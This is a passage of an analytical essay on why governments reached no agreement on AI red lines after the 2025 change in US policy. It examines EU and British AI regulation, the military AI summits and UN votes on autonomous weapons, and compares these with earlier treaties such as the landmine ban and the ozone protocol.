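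Starmer also had his own reasons. In July 2024, before the American election, his government commissioned a plan to use AI for economic growth, which it published a week before Trump took office. He wanted American AI companies to build data centres in Britain, so he would have been cautious about regulating them under any president.

Britain is still the clearest case of a government following Washington. The dates fit, and there are reports of the motive, though they rely on anonymous sources. Britain's shift was a considerable loss because it had started the summits and ran one of the most capable institutes for testing AI. But in February 2026 it endorsed a text on military AI that the United States refused to sign.

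### The European Union's delay

The EU's AI Act, which became law in August 2024, bans a few uses of AI, such as scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment. These bans took effect on 2 February 2025. The Act also sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Most of these requirements were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, and the EU later agreed to a delay.

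European companies and governments were making the economic case for lighter AI rules long before Trump's return. In June 2023 more than 150 executives, from companies such as Siemens and Renault, warned in an open letter that the EU's AI Act would harm Europe's competitiveness. That November France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for the general-purpose models on which other AI products are built. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, argued in a report for the Commission that Europe was falling behind partly because of its regulation, and counted around 100 EU technology laws. The Commission elected that year based its economic programme on his report.

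The Commission also gave a practical reason for the delay that did not depend on US policy. Companies were supposed to comply with the high-risk duties by following technical standards, and the European bodies responsible for writing those standards were late.

But the competitiveness argument was already well known when the EU adopted the Act in 2024, so it cannot by itself explain why the Commission changed its mind a year later. In July 2025 the Commission was still publicly ruling out a pause. In August Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies, and in November press reports described pressure from the US government and the technology industry. It is hard to separate the effect of this pressure from that of the late standards and lobbying by European companies, since all of them pushed the Commission toward a pause in the same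 months. Trump's threat was also trade policy, which the continuity scenario leaves unchanged. A White House that kept Biden's AI policy would probably not have attacked European AI rules, but it might still have threatened tariffs over European rules on social media and online markets.

The delay matters less for red lines than it may seem, because it postponed paperwork, testing and oversight for systems that remain legal but left the Act's existing bans in force. The EU also remained the only party to have ratified the Council of Europe's convention by October 2026, and its members welcomed the UN scientific panel that the United States came to oppose. The EU therefore relaxed some of its rules at home without giving up on international ones. A government that eases rules for its own companies may be less inclined to propose strict ones abroad, but an international ban on something Europe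 already prohibits would cost European companies nothing extra and would hold back their foreign competitors.

### Military AI: from Seoul to A Coruña

Support for the military AI summits, which the Netherlands started in 2023, did fall after the US changed its policy. These summits are separate from the AI safety summits, although both series met in Seoul in 2024. Each military summit produced a non-binding text.

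| Summit | Governments endorsing the text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | 57 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of 85 attending | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

About two-thirds of the governments present in Seoul in 2024 endorsed the text, compared with about two-fifths in A Coruña, Spain, in 2026. The 2026 declaration had 20 points, including human oversight of AI-enabled weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments and training, according to Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* (2026). Much of this was already in the Political Declaration that the United States itself had written. The fall of about 25 endorsements is too large to dismiss, although the figures are not perfectly comparable, because governments can add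 their names after a summit and the 2026 text may have been more specific than the 2024 one.

*Capacity* reported that delegates gave two reasons why those governments, like the United States, stayed away. They were unsure how alliances between Europe and North America would develop, and they did not want to weaken their own position against competitors.

The first reason involves Washington but not necessarily its AI policy. A European defence ministry might have declined to sign to avoid annoying the White House, a concern that an American signature would have removed. It might also have declined because it thought it could no longer count on American protection and wanted to keep every option open while it rearmed. That doubt came from Trump's attitude to NATO and Ukraine, which the continuity scenario does not change, so an American signature would not have removed it.

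The second reason supports the structural explanation. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called the situation a "prisoner's dilemma", in which governments want responsible use but fear falling behind. He told Reuters that progress by Russia and China made it more urgent both to develop military AI and to keep working on its responsible use. His government decided to sign, as did Britain, Canada, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine, which was then at war with Russia. Fear of disadvantage was evidently not a sufficient reason to refuse a text that took no weapons away, and several of Washington's closest allies signed it even though the United States did not.

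China's refusal began in 2024, while Biden was still president, so the 2025 change in US policy cannot explain it. In A Coruña, China declined to sign a declaration even though the head of its delegation, Li Chijiang, had called for much the same things. According to the foreign ministry's account in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, Li urged countries to keep weapons under human control and to stop pursuing absolute military advantage.

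Jin Liang, a reporter for the Beijing Daily, offered an unofficial explanation. He wrote that China found terms such as "responsible use" too vague and suspected that the framework would preserve Western countries' lead, while China needed room to develop its own military AI. These objections are hard to reconcile, since a text too vague to be worth signing is unlikely to hold anyone back. Jin also gave two reasons that he thought applied to both China and the United States: neither could check whether the other was complying, and the technology was changing faster than anyone could write rules for it.

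Besides withholding its signature, Washington suspended its work on the Political Declaration, despite considerable support for it among allied governments, according to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain*. In June 2026 it also skipped the three days of UN talks on military AI in Geneva, which it had voted against holding. Other governments carried on. The Netherlands and South Korea, both American allies, had sponsored the resolution that set up the talks, and most of the states that attended wanted a permanent UN process to follow. Russia said it would accept one if every decision required consensus. That same week, Kenya announced that it would host the next military AI summit in Nairobi in April 2027.

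### The vote of autumn 2026

The strongest evidence that other governments did not follow Washington comes from the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes all UN members. It has voted on autonomous weapons every autumn since 2023. The United States supported the resolution twice under Biden and opposed it twice under Trump. The table draws on the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*; Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) and *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025); and an AFP report in The Times of Israel, *UN to debate rules for ‘killer robots’*.

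| Committee vote | For | Against | Abstained | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | A report by the Secretary-General |
| November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Consultations in New York |
| November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Completion of the Geneva group's work, "with a view to future negotiations" |
| October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Negotiations |

Support fell by five votes in the year the United States changed sides, then rose by seven, although the resolution now called for more. The five opponents in 2026 were the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. Russia, Belarus and North Korea had already voted against the Assembly's resolution of December 2024, so Israel is the only government that may have followed the United States into opposition. China abstained again, along with Iran and Saudi Arabia. The French researcher Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde described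 China's position to AFP as a "carefully cultivated ambiguity".

Other governments may have become bolder once they had lost the American vote. The 2024 resolution could have opened treaty talks but did not, which Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) attributes to strong opposition from a few governments, above all the United States, then under Biden. The sponsors settled for consultations, and the United States voted yes. By 2026 the United States was going to vote no anyway, so the sponsors had less to gain from keeping the text weak. They also had another reason to ask for negotiations, because the expert group's mandate was running out that autumn. Still, other governments seem to have deferred to Washington more on this subject in 2024 than in 2026.

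The 163 governments that voted for the resolution did not necessarily want a treaty. The International Committee of the Red Cross described the resolution as a call "to negotiate an instrument", Anews reported, and an instrument can be a set of voluntary guidelines. Fewer governments supported binding rules. In September 2026, Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) counted 76 states in favour of moving to negotiations on a binding instrument. Seventy of them were parties to the CCW, a narrow majority of its 128 parties. At the November conference, about 100 countries supported binding rules on a short timetable, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026). Only seven had sponsored the proposal to launch negotiations, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer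 robots agree to more talks* (2026): Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. Of these, only Belgium is a member of NATO.

### Could the majority have negotiated on its own?

Supporters had enough votes in the General Assembly, which decides most matters by a simple majority and important ones by two-thirds of the members voting yes or no. The 163 states that backed the 2026 resolution made up 97% of those voting yes or no. Even the roughly 100 states that wanted binding rules could have reached two-thirds if no more than 50 had voted against them. Willing states could also have started talks outside the UN, as the states that wrote the 1997 landmine treaty did. Either route would have met the Call organisers' most modest goal.

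The committee met in October 2026, before the November CCW conference that would decide the future of the Geneva talks. Just Security had pointed out in the summer that setting up a new process in October might undermine those talks, but that waiting for Geneva would lose time. States waited, and Russia then weakened the result. Some observers and former military officials now say that states should be ready to consider a process outside the CCW, Cyprus Mail reports. But the conference gave the expert group two more years, so governments that would rather not choose can cite its work as a reason to wait until 2028.

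Many governments also had reason to wait because they wanted the major military powers inside the treaty. This is the main way American policy still affected the majority. But Biden's officials had also opposed moving the talks out of Geneva, so in the continuity scenario, states that wanted to negotiate elsewhere would still have faced objections from an American government they were keener to please.

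A treaty without the major military powers would not cover most of the autonomous weapons in use or under development. AFP mentions reports that Russia has used fully autonomous drones against Ukraine, whose own companies are trying to build autonomous swarms. Russia would not join, and Ukraine would be unlikely to give up such weapons while Russia was using them against it. The Red Cross wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people directly or whose effects users cannot predict. For the seven sponsors, such a ban would mostly prevent future purchases.

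Members of the treaty could still agree not to make, sell or host the banned weapons, which would affect their own arms companies and foreign forces based on their territory. They could also forbid their soldiers to help an ally use the weapons. That rule would complicate joint operations between the United States and any NATO country that joined, so most of NATO would probably stay out. The treaty might also stigmatize the weapons, making their use harder for governments to justify. This has happened with some weapons, but the effect is slow and hard to predict, and it would probably be weakest on armies already relying on the technology in a war.

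A group of willing states would have more power over civilian AI than over weapons. American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models, but they want to sell them everywhere. The EU already applies its AI Act to any company that offers AI in its market, wherever the company is based. If the EU, Britain, Japan and Brazil agreed to ban a certain kind of AI, a company could still build it in California or Hangzhou but would lose a large share of its customers. Such a ban would work well against products, such as an app that generates images of child abuse, but would do much less about a dangerous model that a company uses only inside its own laboratory.

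## Have earlier treaties depended on American leadership?

Governments that hesitate to negotiate limits on AI without the United States may be right that such a treaty would achieve little, or they may overestimate how much treaties depend on American leadership. Past agreements can help test this, because American presidents led some of them, abandoned others and stayed out of at least one altogether. If treaties usually fail without American leadership, its loss in 2025 could well explain why there is no agreement on AI. Anyone who blames the policy change has to show why AI is different if other treaties have often succeeded without the United States leading them.

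The table compares six agreements. The main rival is the Soviet Union or Russia, China, or both.

| Agreement | What Washington did, and why | Main rival | In force | Effect on the activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Led, having decided that it did not need the weapons | Soviet Union joined | 1975 | Most members seem to comply, but the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme |
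| Montreal Protocol on ozone, 1987 | Led, as evidence of harm grew and its largest manufacturer came to accept limits | Soviet Union joined | 1989 | Members have phased out about 99% of the chemicals it controls |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, 1996 | Signed first, but the Senate rejected it in 1999 over verification and the reliability of American warheads | Russia ratified, then withdrew its ratification in 2023; China only signed | No | From 1999 to 2024 only North Korea announced nuclear tests |
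| Mine Ban Treaty, 1997 | Stayed out, mainly to keep mines for the defence of South Korea | Russia and China stayed out | 1999 | Members destroyed most of their mines, but five have since left |
| Kyoto Protocol on climate, 1997 | Signed, then rejected it in 2001 over its cost and the lack of limits on developing countries | Russia ratified; China joined without limits | 2005 | Most countries with targets met them, while global emissions rose |
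| Paris climate agreement, 2015 | Led under Obama; left twice under Trump, who called it unfair to American workers | China joined | 2016 | Forecasts of warming have fallen, though how much the agreement contributed is uncertain |

Five of the six entered into force. The exception is the test ban, whose drafters required ratification by 44 listed states. These include China, India and North Korea as well as the United States, so American ratification alone would not have been enough. Kyoto's drafters required ratification by industrialised countries that had produced at least 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. The United States had produced about 36%, so once it left, the treaty could not take effect without Russia. The landmine treaty needed only 40 ratifications, from any states. Drafters can therefore partly control how much a treaty depends on the United States.

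### Biological weapons: a change of policy before a treaty

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons. One influence on him was Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who thought it foolish to develop such weapons when the country already had nuclear ones. Cross (2021) recounts that Meselson met Henry Kissinger, a former colleague who was advising Nixon, by chance at Boston's airport, and that Kissinger then took Meselson's reports to the president. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*, the US biological weapons programme had just reached fruition after 25 years. The United States destroyed its stockpile within three years, and Nuclear Threat Initiative's *United States Biological Overview* notes that it was complying with the Biological Weapons Convention before ratifying it in 1975.

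Britain had proposed a separate ban on biological weapons in July 1969, before Nixon's announcement, and Nixon endorsed the aims of the British draft. The Soviet Union wanted the same treaty to ban chemical weapons too, but the United States refused. The Soviet Union dropped this demand in March 1971, and that August the two countries submitted identical drafts. The convention opened for signature in April 1972, 28 months after Nixon's announcement.

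Of the cases here, this one best supports the policy-turn explanation. The United States changed its policy, the Soviet Union followed, and the result was a binding ban on a whole class of weapons in the middle of the Cold War. Nobody can say how much the American decision influenced the Soviet government, but it removed an obvious reason to refuse.

American leadership helped to get the Soviet Union to sign the convention, but could not make it comply, because the convention has no inspections. Soon after signing, the Soviet government secretly began a large expansion of its biological weapons programme, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed bad meat until 1992, when President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed.

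The nearest parallel in AI is the political promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launches, which the United States made in 2022 and China made in 2024. As with Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons, the United States went first and gave up something it did not want. Biden's officials thought autonomous weapons could be useful and even save lives, so they would have had to change their minds before renouncing those weapons in the same way.

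### Landmines: a treaty without the major military powers

The landmine ban began with a failure in the CCW, the forum where states now discuss autonomous weapons. In May 1996 its parties tightened their rules on mines but could not agree to ban them. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised a conference in Ottawa by inviting governments to return and sign a ban before the end of 1997. Austria supplied the first draft, and 122 states signed the treaty in December 1997.

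The Global Call for AI Red Lines gave governments fifteen months to reach an agreement. That deadline was plausible for a group of willing states, even without the United States, Russia and China. But the landmine campaign had a Canadian foreign minister who set a date, a weapon that everyone could identify and many thousands of visible victims. No government signed the Call, and its organisers had not chosen which red lines they wanted. The change in US policy may have discouraged other governments from leading as Canada did, but it does not explain the lack of a specific proposal.

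The United States was initially open to a ban. President Bill Clinton called for the eventual elimination of anti-personnel mines in 1994, and American diplomats joined the final negotiations in September 1997. They asked for an exception for Korea, another for mines that protect anti-tank mines, and a delay before the ban took effect. The other governments refused, and the Americans left. Accepting these requests to keep the United States in would have given the treaty more reach but weaker rules.

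By 2025, 94 members had destroyed more than 55 million mines, according to Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025), an annual report by the campaign against the weapon. The United States moved some way towards the ban by ending its exports of the mines in 1992 and paying for much of the clearance abroad. The treaty existed without American leadership but relied on this money, which made up about a third of international funding for clearance before the recent US cuts, according to The Nation's *Global Landmine Casualties Reach Four-Year High Amid Conflict Surge* (2025).

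This restraint was easy to reverse. Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026) reports that Biden's government announced two transfers of the mines to Ukraine, a member of the treaty, in late 2024, and that Trump lifted earlier limits on American use in 2025. Biden's decision shows that a government friendly to international rules may still set a ban aside to help an ally at war.

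The treaty is now in trouble, mostly because of Russia. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have left it, the first members to do so. The United Nations reports that they cited the danger since Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million mines, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). That is more than a quarter of the number that all members had destroyed. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that Ukraine has declared its obligations suspended, which the treaty does not allow, and has made and used new mines.

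Mines and other explosives left over from war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. Figures in the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) put about half of them in Myanmar and Syria, neither of which belongs to the treaty. This is weak evidence that the ban protects people where it applies, since both countries have had long civil wars. The withdrawals from the treaty are a more worrying sign for a ban on autonomous weapons. Countries that feel threatened by Russia would find it hardest to keep a ban that Russia hadn't joined, and the governments of Ukraine and its neighbours are among those most interested in military AI.

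### Other agreements without Washington

The landmine treaty is not the only exception. *Cooperating Without America* (Brem and Stiles, 2009) collects cases in which governments reached far-reaching agreements despite American opposition. One is the International Criminal Court, which began work in 2002. The American government threatened to cut military aid to members unless they promised not to hand American citizens over to the court, and many promised. The court still has more than 120 members. American pressure made membership less attractive and weakened the court's reach, but it did not prevent the court from existing.

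The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, another case Brem and Stiles include, is closer to civilian AI because it regulates a profitable technology in which American companies led. It lets countries refuse imports of living genetically modified organisms, such as seeds, as a precaution when the science is uncertain. Governments adopted it in 2000 despite resistance from the United States and other large grain exporters, and it took effect in 2003. It could work without the exporters because importing countries control their own borders. A ban on selling certain AI products would similarly rely on countries' control over their own markets.

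Political scientists have long disagreed about whether cooperation needs a dominant power. According to the theory of hegemonic stability, open trade and similar arrangements last only while a dominant state supports them. Keohane replied in *After Hegemony* that states can cooperate without one, and that international institutions make this easier. He argued that maintaining an institution is usually easier than creating one, because its members already have rules and habits to rely on. The Paris agreement fits this distinction. It survived the first American withdrawal without losing any other member, but American and Chinese leaders had jointly prepared the way for it in 2014. In January 2025 there was no agreement on AI red lines to maintain, so US policy changed while one still had to be created, when leadership matters more.

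### Power, negotiation and ideas

There are several kinds of leadership, and Biden's government did not provide them all. Young (1991), in *Political leadership and regime formation*, distinguishes three. Structural leaders use threats and rewards to turn material power into bargaining leverage. Entrepreneurial leaders use negotiating skill to find a deal that others can accept. Intellectual leaders produce ideas that change how governments understand the problem. Young argues that much of the work of making agreements happens when these kinds of leadership interact. He adds that leaders can affect whether an agreement is reached, when it is reached and what it contains.

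Antarctica shows why good proposals also need power and skilled diplomacy behind them. Proposals in the late 1940s for managing the continent jointly were good but had too little of either, and they failed. In 1958 the United States invited eleven other countries, including the Soviet Union, to negotiate. The twelve countries signed a treaty the next year that bans military bases and nuclear explosions in Antarctica and allows inspections.

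In the ozone talks, the three kinds of leadership came from different people and governments. Two chemists working in California had warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. Mostafa Tolba, the Egyptian head of the UN's environment programme, pushed governments towards a compromise. The United States had bargaining power because it was one of the largest producers and markets, and because members of Congress were proposing to restrict imports from countries that did not act. That power was not enough on its own. Young notes that the scientific case against CFCs was also gaining influence in Germany, which weakened the common position that Britain, France and Germany had taken against the Americans. The protocol also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries outside it, which made staying out expensive.

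The Biden administration supplied ideas and negotiation on AI, most clearly in the Political Declaration on military AI. It also had plenty of power, because American companies dominated the supply of advanced chips and the best models, but it used that power to slow China down. Its January 2025 rule on chip exports let some foreign companies buy more chips if they met security standards, so it evidently knew how to exchange chips for promises. But there is no public sign that it offered China more chips in return for accepting a red line, or threatened to close the American market to AI that crossed one.

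That reduces how much the 2025 change in policy can have hurt the chances of an agreement. Other governments can partly replace American ideas and diplomacy, as Finland and Norway tried to do with their 2026 declaration. They cannot replace American power, but Biden's government had not used that power to support any shared ban. Its general preference for international rules is not enough evidence that it would have started to do so in 2025 or 2026.

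### When American leadership produced no treaty

Most research on how treaties form has looked at treaties that exist. In *International Nonregimes*, Dimitrov, Sprinz and colleagues (2007) object that this leaves scholars without a control group. A factor may seem essential because it appears in every success, even if it is just as common in failures that nobody has studied. The paper describes six problems on which governments had no binding treaty, although one would have been useful.

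In two cases, some American leadership did not lead to a treaty. In September 1991, worried that the collapsing Soviet Union might lose control of its short-range nuclear weapons, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw and destroy many of its own. Mikhail Gorbachev reciprocated. Bush's opening resembled Nixon's in 1969, but no treaty followed. Dimitrov and colleagues explain that Washington was content with unilateral promises, and that Russian planners later found new uses for the weapons. The promises did not provide for inspections, and neither side said how many weapons it had. In the other case, the United States, Japan, France and Australia provided political support and money to protect coral reefs, and no industry was opposed. Governments still preferred an informal network to a treaty, partly because scientists had not shown that the loss of reefs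 in one country harms others.

Talks on a forest treaty, by contrast, failed. Brazil and the United States led the opposition, and in 2000 governments settled for a forum with no power to make policy. Dimitrov and colleagues report that American delegates worked to keep the forum powerless while presenting it as a success to weaken the case for a binding treaty. Some treaty supporters also wanted the forum to achieve nothing, to show that binding rules were necessary. Non-binding work can therefore replace a treaty instead of preparing for one. Biden's officials called their proposals on autonomous weapons preparatory, but the forest talks show that treaty supporters had reason to doubt this.

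On small arms, another of the six problems, countries agreed a treaty after 2007. In December 2006 the United States had cast the only vote against beginning UN work on a treaty to control exports of conventional weapons. Barack Obama's government reversed this position in October 2009, on condition that the talks proceed by consensus. When Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the text in March 2013, its supporters took it to the General Assembly, which adopted it within days by 154 votes to 3. The United States voted in favour, and Russia and China abstained. The Arms Trade Treaty took effect in December 2014, although the United States never ratified it.

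The Arms Trade Treaty is probably the best example of a change in US policy helping a treaty that most governments already wanted. The UN General Assembly adopted it three and a half years after that change, which is longer than the time between January 2025 and the Call's deadline. Supporters got past a consensus rule by taking the text to the General Assembly, as they had done with the nuclear test ban in 1996 after India blocked it in Geneva. The United States voted for the text both times, whereas Biden's officials opposed moving talks on autonomous weapons out of the CCW, which also works by consensus.

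Adding these cases to the original six gives every combination of American role and result:

| | Treaty in force | No treaty in force |
|---|---|---|
| Washington took the lead or backed the effort | Biological weapons, ozone, arms trade, Paris climate agreement | Nuclear test ban, short-range nuclear weapons, coral reefs |
| Washington opposed the treaty, or left before it took effect | Landmines, Kyoto, biosafety, International Criminal Court | Forests, competition law |

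### How far the comparison reaches

The number of cases in each box means little because the cases are not a random sample. The original six all produced finished texts, so talks that collapsed early are missing. The outcomes could also have many causes. If five factors matter, such as the American role, the rival's attitude, what states would give up under the ban, how easily others can check compliance and public pressure, six cases leave zero degrees of freedom by the counting rule Fearon uses. The thirteen in the table leave seven, which is still few. Several cases are also hard to classify. For example, the United States called for an end to landmines, later refused the ban and then paid to remove them.

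AI is also worth much more than anything these treaties restricted. CFCs were useful, but substitutes were on the way, and anthrax had little economic value. Carbon emissions are the only comparable case, because fossil fuels run through the whole economy. Governments first set binding emissions targets that left out the largest emitters, and later included everyone by letting each country choose its own target. If climate is the better guide, limits that sacrificed much of AI's economic value would have been hard to agree on under any president. The comparison is less useful for limits with little economic effect, such as a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons.

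### Necessary, sufficient or helpful

American leadership is not necessary for a treaty, since the landmine, biosafety and criminal court treaties were made without it. It is not sufficient either, as the test ban and coral reef cases show. It does seem to help, especially with rivals. The Soviet Union accepted a separate ban on biological weapons after Nixon gave up America's, and China joined the Paris agreement after working on it with Obama. In both cases the United States was offering to do something itself. A government like Biden's could have made such an offer on nuclear launches, but Biden's had shown no intention of making one on autonomous weapons.

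A treaty's success depends more on who joins and whether others can detect cheating than on American leadership. The Soviet Union joined the biological weapons ban and secretly broke it. Russia never joined the landmine ban, and its war in Ukraine is now leading members to withdraw. The ozone treaty worked because companies had substitutes for the banned chemicals and countries that stayed out lost trade.

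American participation would matter more for a treaty on the most advanced AI than it did for the landmine treaty, because most of the leading AI developers are American companies. But the United States could participate without leading, by joining a treaty that Austria or Brazil had drafted. And even if it drafted the treaty itself, the Senate could still reject it, as it did the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.
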